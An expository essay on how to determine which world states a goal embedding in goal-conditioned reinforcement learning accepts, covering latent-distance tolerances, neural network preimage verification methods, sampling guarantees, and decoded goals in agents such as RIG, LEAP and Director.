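# Recovering Which World States a Goal Embedding Picks Out

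## Goal embeddings and the states that satisfy them

A goal embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that specifies what an artificial agent should bring about. Robots and simulated characters that learn by trial and error often receive their goals in this form. Typically, an engineer supplies a picture of the desired outcome, a neural network converts it into a vector, and the agent acts to make its surroundings match that vector, so the engineer doesn't have to write a separate scoring rule for every task. However, to check a goal before the agent pursues it, a person needs to know which situations would satisfy it, and nobody can tell that by looking at a few hundred numbers.

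### Policies, encoders and latent distance

Agents of this kind come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, numbers that score the consequences of its actions. The agent learns a policy, a function that takes the current state of the world and returns the next action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so one network can serve many tasks. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a robot arm this way to push a box to any target position on a table. They gave each goal a yes-or-no test on states, and any state that passed counted as achieving the goal. For the box, the test was whether it lay within a fixed tolerance of the target, regardless of where the arm finished. A goal in this sense is the set of states that pass its test. *General agents contain world models* (2025)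 formally defines a goal in the same way, as a set of states, and adds a time horizon for reaching that set.

A person can read such a set directly from the target coordinates and the tolerance, but not from the output of a learned encoder, a neural network that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a vector in a latent space. Given a picture of the desired outcome, the encoder produces a goal embedding, which the policy receives in place of the picture. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAGR* that the goal encoder in most current methods has no access to the agent's current state. The goal embedding therefore stays the same throughout a run, so an inspector has only one vector to examine.

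A goal embedding alone does not determine which states satisfy it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as an embedding paired with a goal-achievement function, which measures progress toward the goal. In many systems that function is latent distance, which is any measure of how far a state's vector lies from the goal embedding. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), contrasts two ways of rewarding the agent. The first gives a reward only when the state accomplishes the goal, so the agent has almost no signal to learn from until its first success. The second maps the state and goal into the same latent space and uses the negative of the distance between them as the reward, so the reward rises as the state gets closer to the goal.

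In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) use the second kind for robot manipulation. They encode the last frame of each demonstration video, average the resulting vectors, and reward the robot for approaching the average. The average need not be the encoding of any one scene, so even the people who built the goal may have no image that matches it.

Latent distance can also guide planning. The planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) encodes a goal image and tests candidate action sequences in a world model, a network that predicts how actions change the state. It searches for a sequence whose predicted final vector is close to the goal embedding. Each run from a starting state, real or simulated, is called a rollout.

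### A room with 1,250 states

One example is a room whose floor is a five-by-five grid. A block sits in one of the 25 cells, a robot arm hangs over one of the cells (possibly the block's), and a lamp is on or off. The room has 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250 possible states.

The encoder keeps only the block's cell, so it maps the 1,250 states to 25 possible outputs. Each output stands for 50 states, which have the block in the same cell but cover every combination of the arm's 25 positions and the lamp's two settings.

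An engineer wants the block in the center cell with the lamp on. The engineer arranges the room that way, photographs it and encodes the photograph as a goal embedding. The embedding contains no information about the lamp, so all 50 states with the block in the center match it perfectly. The engineer wanted only the 25 that also have the lamp on.

### The accepted set

Write f for the encoder, z for the goal embedding, D for the latent distance and ε for the tolerance, the cut-off at which a state counts as a match. The accepted set is then

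A(z) = {s : D(f(s), z) ≤ ε}

or, in words, all states whose vectors lie within ε of the goal embedding. Here f(s) is shorthand for the encoding of whatever the sensors record in state s, so two states that look identical to the camera share a vector whatever the encoder does.

The formula follows *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), which examines which input texts produce nearly the same activation, or internal vector, in a language model. The set of all inputs that a function maps to a given output is the preimage of that output. *InversionView* adds a tolerance, so the set also includes inputs whose activations are close to the given one. For agents, we replace inputs with states and the activation with a goal embedding.

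In *InversionView*, the researcher chooses both D and the tolerance ε. For an agent, D usually comes with the system, because a designer built it into the reward or the planner, but ε is less settled. A planner that simply minimizes distance has no cut-off, so whoever inspects the goal has to pick one. A yes-or-no reward needs a tolerance because the chance of hitting the goal exactly in a continuous space is zero, as Salt and Gallagher (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their tolerances varied greatly by task. An agent controlling a motor had to stay within 0.001 of its target for ten steps, while an agent in a maze only had to come within 0.45.

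In the room, raising ε enlarges the set of states that satisfy the goal. Suppose the encoder outputs the block's row and column, and D is straight-line distance. With ε below 1, the goal embedding accepts the original 50 states. At ε = 1 it also accepts states with the block in any of the four neighboring cells, for a total of 250. At ε = 3 it accepts all 1,250 states. Real networks behave in the same way. For one activation in a model that adds numbers, Huang and colleagues found that the inputs accepted under a strict threshold all had the same leading digit in each number. Under a looser threshold, they shared only the pair of leading digits, in either order. For another activation, any tolerance of 0.0184 or more accepted every possible input.

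The choice of D can do more damage, because it determines which differences count. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, observe that a vector can encode an object's position and orientation accurately enough for another network to recover them, even though they barely affect the latent distance. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) reports that, on all nine object-handling tasks tested, distances computed over the whole image gave more weight to the robot arm than to the object. In a block-pushing task, the latent distance ranked the block's true progress correctly only 54% of the time, because a moving marker for the agent dominated the changes in the image.

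A second encoder for the room might record whether the lamp is on, but so faintly that switching the lamp shifts the vector by less than ε. Someone trying to read a goal from this encoder could use a network that reconstructs pictures from vectors. The network might draw the lamp correctly every time, even though the goal would accept the lamp on or off.

### Four sets of states

The accepted set is only one of four sets that people may have in mind when they ask what a goal embedding "means."

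| Set | What determines it | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted set: states with nearly the same vector as the goal | Encoder, D and ε | 50 states, block in the center |
| States that count as success | The test inside the reward or planner, or the benchmark's own rule | 50 if the test looks only at the block |
| States where runs in fact end | Policy, starting state, physics | Perhaps a handful |
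| Intended set: states the designer would count as the goal achieved | The designer | 25, block in the center and lamp on |

The states a goal embedding accepts differ from those counted as successes when training and scoring use different criteria. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent learns from distances between embeddings, but a run succeeds when known coordinates, such as the object's position, fall inside a goal region, regardless of the embedding. Protopapa and colleagues found that several states could be close to the goal in latent space and still fail the actual success condition. They added a small classifier that learns to recognize finished scenes and gives a bonus reward when it is confident. Because the classifier reads the same frozen vectors, it can distinguish nearby states but not states with identical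 vectors.

Where a run ends also depends on the planner or policy. A planner chooses actions by their predicted outcome, and predictions can be wrong, so *PhyLatent* (2026) reports both the predicted distance to the goal and the distance from the state actually reached for each plan. If the room's policy never touches the light switch and every run starts with the lamp off, every run also ends with it off. The reward then records success each time, but the engineer never gets the intended result.

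Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, give some measure of how much an agent's success depends on things other than the goal vector. They built goal vectors for simulated mazes from exact shortest-path distances and then added noise. Even when the vectors had lost essentially all information about the order of distant goals, success fell by only 6.4 points under one learning algorithm and 5.1 under another, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Giving the policy a better encoding of its own position raised success in one maze from 32% to 84%. The noise stayed fixed throughout training, so the policy could still use a distorted vector as a label for its goal. The experiment therefore shows that the geometry of the goal vector is a poor guide to where the agent will end up, but not that policies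 ignore their goals.

The intended set exists only in the designer's head or in a written specification, and the accepted set can include states the designer didn't intend or exclude states they did. In the room example, the goal is too loose. Robot learning often has the opposite problem. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) studied training that treats a complete future state as the goal, so that a robot asked to place a cube must also reproduce the recorded gripper position and joint velocities. They added a query, with one bit per variable, that marks which variables count. Average success on manipulation tasks, judged by the benchmark's own rule, rose from 24.5% to 55.0%. In simple point mazes, where the full-state goal already matched the task, it hardly changed (47.2% to 47.5%). Their method works on named variables, so anyone can check whether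 the lamp counts by reading its bit, whereas a goal embedding has no such readable bit.

### Why encoders merge states

Discarding information does not make the room's encoder defective, since that is much of an encoder's purpose. A goal photograph records shadows, camera noise and the exact pose of the arm, and an agent that tried to reproduce them all would waste effort or fail. Protopapa and colleagues deliberately give the robot zero weight when they encode a scene, so that only the objects count.

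Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, state precisely what a good goal encoding should keep and what it should drop. It should be sufficient, meaning that it holds enough information for an optimal policy. It should also be noise-invariant, meaning that it drops whatever has no bearing on reaching the goal. Their construction describes a goal g by its temporal distance from every state. In a deterministic world this is the number of steps on the shortest path, written d\*(s, g), and the representation is the whole function

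φ(g) = (s ↦ d\*(s, g))

With K states, a goal's embedding is a list of K numbers, one for each state. By the sufficiency theorem, some policy that sees only the current state and this list does as well as the best possible policy from every start and for every goal. Intuitively, in the deterministic case, the policy can choose an action that leads to a state with a smaller number. By the noise-invariance theorem, two observations of the same underlying state receive the same list if each observation reveals exactly one underlying state and the reward depends on matching underlying states rather than pixels. In practice, a network has to approximate the list. When Park and colleagues added random noise to the goals in three test environments, their approximation held up better than the raw goals did.

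These theorems justify less merging than the room's encoder performs. Suppose two goals differ only in the lamp. From the state that matches the first goal exactly, the first goal is zero steps away and the second is at least one, so the two goals have different lists. The exact construction would merge observations that differ only in flicker or camera noise, but keep all 1,250 states apart.

The room's encoder is sufficient for a narrower family of goals of the form "block in this cell," because the policy still gets the arm's position from its current observation and doesn't need it in the goal. Park and colleagues similarly note that a four-legged robot's location in a maze is enough to represent the goal well, though controlling the legs requires every joint angle.

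So whether a merger is harmless depends on which goals the designer had in mind. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) illustrates this with a walk to the park. All routes are equivalent to a person who only wants to get there. Once the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't. Similarly, the engineer who wants the lamp on needs to distinguish states by whether the lamp is on, but the encoder's categories were fixed before anyone specified that goal.

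### From the vector back to the states

A single state is easy to test by encoding it, measuring its distance to the goal embedding and comparing that distance with ε. A computer could run this membership check on all 1,250 states of the room in an instant. Checking every possible scene is infeasible for a camera-based agent, because even the small color images in Park and colleagues' experiments, at 64 by 64 pixels, contain 12,288 numbers each.

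Inspectors therefore work backwards from the vector, using four main methods. Decoding uses a generative network to turn the vector back into an image or text. Retrieval searches recorded observations for those whose vectors best match the goal embedding, as *UniJEPA* (2026) does to show what a predicted vector contains. Captioning uses a model to generate a description in words from the vector. Input optimization adjusts an input step by step until its vector matches the target.

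Each method returns a few examples or a partial description. Coverage is how much of the accepted set those examples represent. Five distinct states from the room would be a tenth of the 50 accepted states. If someone drew them at random, the chance that all five have the lamp on would be about 2.5%, so the engineer would almost certainly notice that the goal accepts the lamp either on or off.

But these methods do not sample evenly from the accepted set. A decoder has to show the lamp either on or off, and will tend to show it as it appeared in the training images. Retrieval can return only what somebody recorded. If the lamp was on throughout the recordings, five hundred retrieved photographs would show it on, each would pass the membership check, and the engineer would approve the goal without seeing that the lamp is off in half of the states it accepts. This leaves open what a handful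 of examples can establish about the accepted states that nobody has looked at.

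## Mathematical results on computing the full set of accepted states

With a full list of accepted states, an engineer would not have to worry about what a few examples leave out. Nobody can produce that list for a robot with a camera, although checking whether any one image is accepted takes only one run of the encoder.

The inspector, however, wants to know whether every accepted state is acceptable to the designer. A single bad state would disprove this, so even a million good ones don't prove it if other accepted states remain unchecked. Researchers have worked out a good deal about how hard such claims are to prove, though mostly for small classifiers and controllers, not for goal encoders.

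### How many images share a vector

Suppose, for illustration, that a smooth encoder turns one of Park and colleagues' 12,288-number images into 1,024 numbers. Take an image that matches the goal embedding exactly and consider how its pixels could change without changing the vector. For very small changes the encoder behaves like a linear function, so holding each of the 1,024 outputs fixed imposes one linear equation on the 12,288 pixel changes. If the equations are independent, the number of directions they leave free is

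12,288 − 1,024 = 11,264

These directions join up into a curved surface with 11,264 dimensions, and every image on it has the same vector. This is the typical case because, by Sard's theorem, the equations are independent at every matching image for almost every goal vector. A tolerance above zero thickens the surface in the other 1,024 directions. Trying just two values along each free direction would mean testing 2^11,264 images, a number with 3,391 digits.

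But most of these pixel arrays depict no real state. A robot arm with seven joints and one rigid block has about 13 adjustable quantities: seven joint angles, three numbers for the block's position and three for its orientation. If the camera and lighting stay fixed, the images the camera can record occupy only a 13-dimensional subset of pixel space, and 1,024 numbers are more than enough to distinguish them all. So the count proves that the encoder merges a vast number of images, but not that it merges any two states the robot could reach. The room's encoder merges states because it discards information about the arm and the lamp, regardless of how many pixels the camera has. The free directions matter most for input optimization, where nothing restricts the result to images a camera could record.

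### Proving that no accepted state is bad

To show that every accepted state is acceptable, it is enough to show that no state is both accepted and bad. Computer scientists have studied this kind of question for networks built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The standard problem takes a network, a set of linear inequalities on its inputs and another set on its outputs, and asks whether any input satisfies the first set and produces an output that satisfies the second.

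Acceptance is easy to write in this form. If D is the largest difference in any one coordinate, "within ε of the goal embedding" becomes 2,048 linear inequalities on the encoder's output. Badness is harder to write this way, because no linear inequality on pixels expresses "the lamp is off." It would require attaching a second network that recognizes lamps, and the proof would be only as reliable as that network.

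Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this verification problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed input is bad. A method that could quickly find a bad input, or rule one out, for every network would also give quick solutions to every other problem whose answers are quick to confirm. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which is still an open question.

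The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause holds, a clause being a condition such as "a or b or not c." The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − x handles "not." For "or," the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output adds up the results for all n clauses, so it reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether a network can reach a given output could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

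A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would break the correspondence. To exclude them, Katz and colleagues had the network compute max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) for a small number δ, and required the result to lie between 0 and δ. But an input of 0.5 gives 0, so this test doesn't exclude it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, fixed this part of the proof and a gap in the argument that solutions can be checked quickly. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so even shallow encoders can face it.

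An inspector may also want to know how common the bad states are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a counting problem and gives an exact method. The method uses a verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains any that break a safety rule and whether it contains any that obey it. If the region contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats both checks on each half, until every region contains only one kind. Adding up the sizes of the rule-breaking regions gives the count. One toy network took two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs broke the rule.

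They proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. It is at least as hard as verification, since anyone who knows the count knows whether it is zero. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) cites the same barrier to computing exact preimages and computes approximate ones instead.

### Exact preimages, one linear piece at a time

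Exact computation is still possible for small networks because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning zero. For any combination of these settings, the network is linear on the region of inputs that produce it. The inputs in that region whose outputs satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a polytope, a flat-sided shape, such as a box or pyramid, in any number of dimensions. The preimage is the union of the polytopes from all the regions.

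Two ReLUs, for example, can compute the absolute value of a number x, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If the goal is an output between 1 and 2, the network accepts inputs from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1, so even this small network has an accepted set in two separate parts. A search that starts at x = 3 and lowers x until the output meets the goal would stop at 2, without revealing that the negative part exists.

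In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret used exact preimages to check whether networks that steer aircraft away from each other produce the intended decisions. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) describes how to compute preimages for piecewise-linear networks in general, and suggests searching the whole preimage for the input that scores highest on some other measure. For a goal embedding, that input could be the most harmful state the goal accepts.

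The exact method is limited by the number of pieces, since n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of settings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, ran it on a network that assigns a car to one of four parking lots. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of ten ReLUs. Each preimage took 53 minutes on average, compared with 106 minutes for a set of collision-avoidance networks. The method could not handle controllers with two layers of 64 ReLUs, which are still far smaller than any image encoder.

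### Bounds from inside and outside

Most recent methods approximate the preimage with an outer and an inner bound instead of computing it exactly. The outer bound is a region that provably contains every accepted input, but it may also contain rejected ones. The inner bound is a region that provably contains only accepted inputs, but it may miss some of them.

If the outer bound contains no bad state, the accepted set doesn't either, so the goal is safe in that respect. A bad state inside the inner bound proves that the goal is too loose. In the room, "block in the center cell, lamp on" is a valid inner bound, since the goal embedding accepts all 25 of those states. Those are exactly the states the engineer wanted, so an engineer who mistook this bound for the whole accepted set would approve the goal. "Block somewhere in the middle row" is a valid outer bound with 250 states. It includes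 states with the lamp off, but that alone doesn't show that the goal accepts any of them.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, enclose the set of accepted inputs with flat boundaries. For each of several directions in the input space, they compute a value that no accepted input can fall below, then rule out every input below it. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they replace the bent graph of each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with a triangle that encloses it, which makes the problem much easier. The resulting boundary may sit farther out than necessary, but it never cuts off an accepted input. For a controller followed over ten time steps, the region they found had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with about 4,000 times for an earlier method.

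Zhang and colleagues compute inner bounds as well. They find a linear function that is never greater than the network's output, so wherever this function meets the requirement, the network must meet it too. If the resulting region is too small, they split the input space in two and bound each half separately. They can also split on a ReLU, treating the inputs that switch it on separately from those that switch it off. The unit is exactly linear in each half, so it no longer adds error. The process can stop at any time with a valid inner bound. The bound is guaranteed to lie inside the preimage, but they estimate the share of the preimage it covers by random sampling.

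*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at this scale. Its system, PREMAP2, uses an improved method for choosing which ReLU to split. Given ten minutes per case, it found inner bounds covering at least 90% of the preimage in 70% of attempts on a traffic-sign classifier, compared with 36% for the original PREMAP. But only a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels could vary in each picture, so at most 108 of the 3,072 color values were free, and the output condition concerned only which class scored highest. An unrestricted search for the accepted set of a goal embedding would have all 12,288 values free and would have to match 1,024 outputs.

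Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, instead design the network so that its preimages are easy to write down. Their model, TRIO, computes

F(x) = min over r of [β_r + φ_r(d_r(x))]

Here d_r is a stretched distance from a learned center, φ_r always increases with that distance, and β_r is a constant. F(x) is at most g exactly when at least one of the bracketed terms is, and each term is at most g inside an ellipsoid around its center. So the preimage is a union of ellipsoids, however complicated the φ_r are. On a task with two inputs, TRIO returned its complete preimage in 0.01 seconds. PREMAP2 took 228 seconds to cover 80% of the preimage of an ordinary network trained on the same data.

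| Method | Problem | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, run by Zhang and colleagues | Two inputs, two layers of 10 ReLUs | Whole preimage | 53 minutes |
| PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues | Same network | Inner bound, 94.5% covered | 1.1 seconds |
| PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues | Aircraft controller, two layers of 256 ReLUs | Inner bound, 75% covered | 9.8 minutes |
| INVPROP, Kotha and colleagues | Drone controller, six inputs, 73 neurons | Outer box for the position | 3.6 minutes |
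| PREMAP2, Björklund and colleagues | Patches of up to 36 pixels, convolutional network | Inner bound, at least 90% covered in 70% of attempts | 3.4 minutes on average, including failures |
| TRIO, Hess and Feuerriegel | Two inputs, purpose-built model | Whole preimage of that model | 0.01 seconds |

Kotha and colleagues also report results for an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, but they were proving that small changes to a given image would not alter the detection, which doesn't require mapping a preimage.

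TRIO looks promising for goal embeddings because latent distance is a single number for each state. Someone could train a TRIO model to predict the distance to a particular goal embedding, then use its ellipsoids to find the accepted set. The result would be exact for the substitute model, but not for the encoder the agent uses. The number of ellipsoids is another obstacle. Hess and Feuerriegel prove an error bound proportional to Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of ellipsoids and d is the number of inputs. Halving this bound takes four times as many ellipsoids with two inputs, and about a million times as many with twenty.

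*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can handle larger problems because its guarantees hold with high confidence instead of absolutely. The method uses a collection of randomized decision trees to propose regions of the preimage, then refines the regions by drawing more samples. The guarantees cover both how much of each region belongs to the preimage and how much of the preimage the regions capture together.

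### What 300 clean samples establish

Sampling also gives a guarantee without any trees or polytopes. Suppose a share p of the states a sampler produces is bad. One sample is good with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n independent samples are all good is

(1 − p)^n

If the bad share is p = 1%, the chance that n = 300 samples include no bad ones is about 4.9%, and it is lower for larger shares. An inspector who finds no bad samples among 300 can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the bad share is below about 1%. For other sample sizes the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean samples.

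This works for an encoder of any size, but p is the fraction of the sampler's outputs that are bad, which may be very different from the fraction of accepted states that are bad. Ten independent, uniform draws from the room's accepted states would all have the lamp on about 0.1% of the time. If a decoder draws the lamp on 95% of the time, ten independent draws would all have it on with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%.

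Three hundred samples would almost certainly reveal that decoder's lamp-off states. But if it drew the lamp off in only one of every thousand images, 300 samples would miss those states about 74% of the time. A decoder that never draws the lamp off will pass every time. The engineer would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of the decoder's images are bad, even though half of the accepted states are bad.

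Huang and colleagues distinguish the correctness of decoded examples (each one belongs to the accepted set) from their completeness (together they represent the set). Running each sample through the encoder checks membership, which guarantees correctness but not completeness. To assess completeness, they needed other evidence, including an enumeration of inputs in one task.

Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it underrepresents. Björklund and colleagues support such weights in PREMAP2, and use a standard formula to check how much information remains:

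effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose the decoder that shows the lamp on 95% of the time produces 300 images, 285 with the lamp on and 15 with it off. To restore the even split, each lamp-on image gets a weight of about 0.53 and each lamp-off image a weight of 10. The effective sample size is then 57, so the 300 images are about as informative as 57 evenly drawn ones. But the engineer needs to know the true split to choose the weights, and the inspection was supposed to find that split. The formula also doesn't account for kinds of state that are missing from the sample. Ten images that all show the lamp on get equal weights, so their effective sample size is ten.

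### Agents that search for a match

Even a uniform sample of the accepted set would not predict where the agent ends up, because the agent does not pick accepted states at random. In the room example, a planner that stops at the first match does not need to touch the light switch, so the lamp stays as it was at the start, no matter how often the decoder samples states where it is on.

Searching through many candidates also turns up rare states. Suppose 0.5% of the outcomes a planner considers are bad matches for the goal, a share too small to be ruled out by 300 samples with no bad matches. Among 1,000 independent candidates, the chance of at least one bad match is about 99.3%. If the encoder places bad matches slightly closer to the goal embedding than good ones, a planner that picks the closest candidate will choose a bad match almost every time.

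One remedy is to sample the agent's own behavior. If 300 independent rollouts all end well, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of bad endings, as long as the starting states, policy and environment match those in the test. A proof that the accepted set contains no bad state would hold regardless of how the agent searches, so verification is worth pursuing even though it can only handle small networks so far.

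These results don't determine how severe the problems are in a given agent. NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless P equals NP, but particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, although a naive search could have required checking 2^300 cases. The dimension count also doesn't show which differences between states an encoder ignores. An encoder with 11,264 free directions might give a different embedding to every state its robot can reach, or it might give the same embedding to lamp on and lamp off. Finding out requires examining that encoder.

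## Illustrations from agents: decoded goals, nearest states and rollouts

Papers about goal-seeking agents often include pictures of the goals. The researchers take a goal embedding from one of the agent's runs, turn it into something visible and print it beside what the agent did. Like a medical case report on a single patient, such a figure can show that something happens but not how often.

Researchers illustrate a goal embedding by decoding it into a picture, looking up the known states closest to it, or running the agent and recording where it stops. The best-known examples come from agents built between 2018 and 2023. Researchers can use the same methods on newer agents, but many of these learn in a way that makes a decoded picture harder to trust.

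### Decoding with an autoencoder

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, trained simulated and real robot arms to match a goal image, with camera images as the only input. Their system, RIG, uses a variational autoencoder, which trains an encoder and a decoder together. For each number in the vector, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder has to work from a random draw within that range. Training maximizes

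E[log p(image | z)] − β · KL(q(z | image) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second penalizes the encoder when its distribution of vectors, q, differs from a fixed bell curve, p. KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and β sets the balance between the terms.

After the autoencoder is trained, the agent uses the encoder's mean as its vector, and its reward is the negative straight-line distance to the goal embedding. Training pulls the vectors toward the bell curve, so a vector drawn at random from the curve usually decodes into a plausible scene. RIG can therefore generate practice goals that nobody ever photographed, which people can see only by decoding them.

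The test goals did start as images, and Nair and colleagues print each one next to its reconstruction. If a detail is missing from the reconstruction, the encoder may have discarded it, or the vector may still contain it and the decoder may have failed to reproduce it. Comparing the two images doesn't reveal which happened. The encodings are also unreliable for images very different from the training images. As the policy improved, it could reach scenes that weren't in the autoencoder's training data, so the researchers kept training the autoencoder on new images as the agent explored.

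Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) added a planner in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*. Their system, LEAP, divides a 100-step task into four stretches of 25 steps and searches the latent space for three subgoals that the policy could reach one after another. The search penalizes vectors that are unlikely under the bell curve. LEAP then decodes the first subgoal into an image and gives that image to the policy, so readers of the paper see the same image that the policy received.

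In the published example, a simulated arm has to push a puck to a target and then move its hand somewhere else. The reconstructed subgoals show the hand approaching the puck, starting to push it, and finishing the push. Above each reconstruction is the camera image from the moment the agent reached that subgoal. This is better evidence than a goal photograph beside its own reconstruction, because the planner generated the subgoal vectors and the camera images show that similar states were physically possible. But the example covers only one plan from one starting position, and it doesn't show which other puck positions the policy would have treated as reaching the subgoal.

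A realistic decoded image is weak evidence that the goal is sensible, because a decoder trained on real scenes tends to draw realistic ones even from a vector that no real state would produce. In a simpler navigation task, Nasiriany and colleagues let the planner adjust the pixels of its subgoals directly, and the resulting images matched no valid state. When it searched for vectors instead, the decoded images showed recognizable scenes.

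### How Director sets and displays its goals

Director, which Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, chooses its own goals throughout a run. One policy, the manager, sets goals, and another, the worker, tries to reach them. The process has five steps:

1. A world model combines the latest camera image with its own previous state and the last action to produce a new state of 1,024 numbers. An image decoder learns to reconstruct the camera image from those numbers.
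2. A second autoencoder compresses the 1,024 numbers into a code with eight rows, picking one of eight options in each row. It also learns to expand the code back into 1,024 numbers.
3. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code, and the autoencoder expands it into a goal embedding.
4. For the next eight steps, the worker chooses actions that bring the state closer to the goal embedding. In the standard version this is the worker's only reward, while the manager learns from the task's reward and a bonus for novelty.
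5. When a person wants to look, the image decoder from the first step turns the goal embedding into a picture.

The manager has 8⁸ = 16,777,216 codes to choose from. At a thousand pictures a second, a computer could draw every goal available to a trained Director in under five hours. Each of those goals would still have an accepted set of its own, and the worker's reward determines what belongs in it. For a goal g and state s, that reward is

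r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖

This "max-cosine" reward equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by the shorter length divided by the longer. It reaches 1 only when the vectors are identical. If an inspector counted 0.9 or more as a match, the matches would include a state that points in the goal's direction but is 10% too short, and a state of the right length that points up to about 26 degrees away. Hafner and colleagues avoided ordinary cosine similarity, which ignores length, because the worker could stay near the origin, where a small movement is enough to point in any direction.

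They then decoded the goals from episodes in several environments. In Ant Maze, a simulated four-legged robot explores a maze with colored walls, which it sees through a camera on its body. The decoded goals in one maze showed a purple wall, then the object that gives the reward, then the brown wall behind that object, and the robot headed for each in turn. The manager chose many intermediate goals early in training, then fewer and more distant ones as the worker became able to reach them.

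Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game with an inventory at the bottom of the screen. The decoded goals showed more wood, stone and wooden tools in the inventory, and the worker collected wood and made a pickaxe and a sword. As night fell, the goals showed a cave or a small island where the player could hide from monsters. In Walker, where a simulated two-legged body has to walk, the goals showed the body leaning forward with both feet off the ground above a shifting floor pattern, and the worker had to find the leg movements.

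Some of these goals are readable only because the screen displays facts that would otherwise be invisible. Hafner (2022), in a blog post also titled *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, describes another example, a game where the agent has to step on colored pads in the right order. An on-screen record of the pads already pressed showed part of the goal. A robot in a kitchen has no such record, so a picture of its goal couldn't show which tasks it should already have done. Even a clear picture may need explaining. In one maze game, the decoded goals showed an animation that plays after the agent collects the reward, which a viewer who didn't know the game wouldn't understand.

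### What the pictures leave out and fill in

Hafner and colleagues point out that their images cannot show velocity. Director builds each state from a history of observations, so a goal embedding can specify how fast a body is moving. Hafner and colleagues think the Walker goals probably included high forward speed. But a still picture of a body leaning forward in mid-air could show a sprint or a fall. Two goals with different velocities could decode into the same picture, and a viewer would have no reason to suspect they differed.

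The history also complicates the membership check, because Director's world model needs the previous state and action as well as the decoded picture to encode it. The inspector therefore has to supply a short run that leads up to the picture, and different runs can give different vectors for the same picture.

A Director goal is a single point, so it sets a target for all 1,024 numbers, and the worker's reward depends on all of them. Hafner and colleagues also suggest that distributions or masks would let the manager set targets only for the relevant parts of the state. The query bits that Vélez García and colleagues added do this for named variables. Without a mask, a decoded Crafter goal shows both an inventory and the land around the player, and a viewer has to guess which matters. Hafner and colleagues judged that the manager put less effort into the surroundings than into the inventory.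 That may well be true of how the manager chose its goals, but the worker still earned reward for matching both.

A mask would not settle how to draw the rest of the picture, since a decoder has to fill every pixel whatever the vector leaves out. Many decoders, including Director's, learn by minimizing squared error, which makes the result easy to calculate. Take the room again, where the vector records only the block's cell. Suppose the lamp was on in a share p of the training images with the block in the center. If a lit lamp has brightness 1 and a dark one 0, the average error from painting it with brightness x is

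p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is smallest at x = p. If the lamp was on in 95% of the images, the decoder paints it at 95% brightness, and a viewer would say that it is on. The arm comes out worse. If it hung over each of the 25 cells equally often, the decoder would paint it over every cell at 4% strength. The picture would seem to show a room with no arm, which is not one of the 1,250 possible states.

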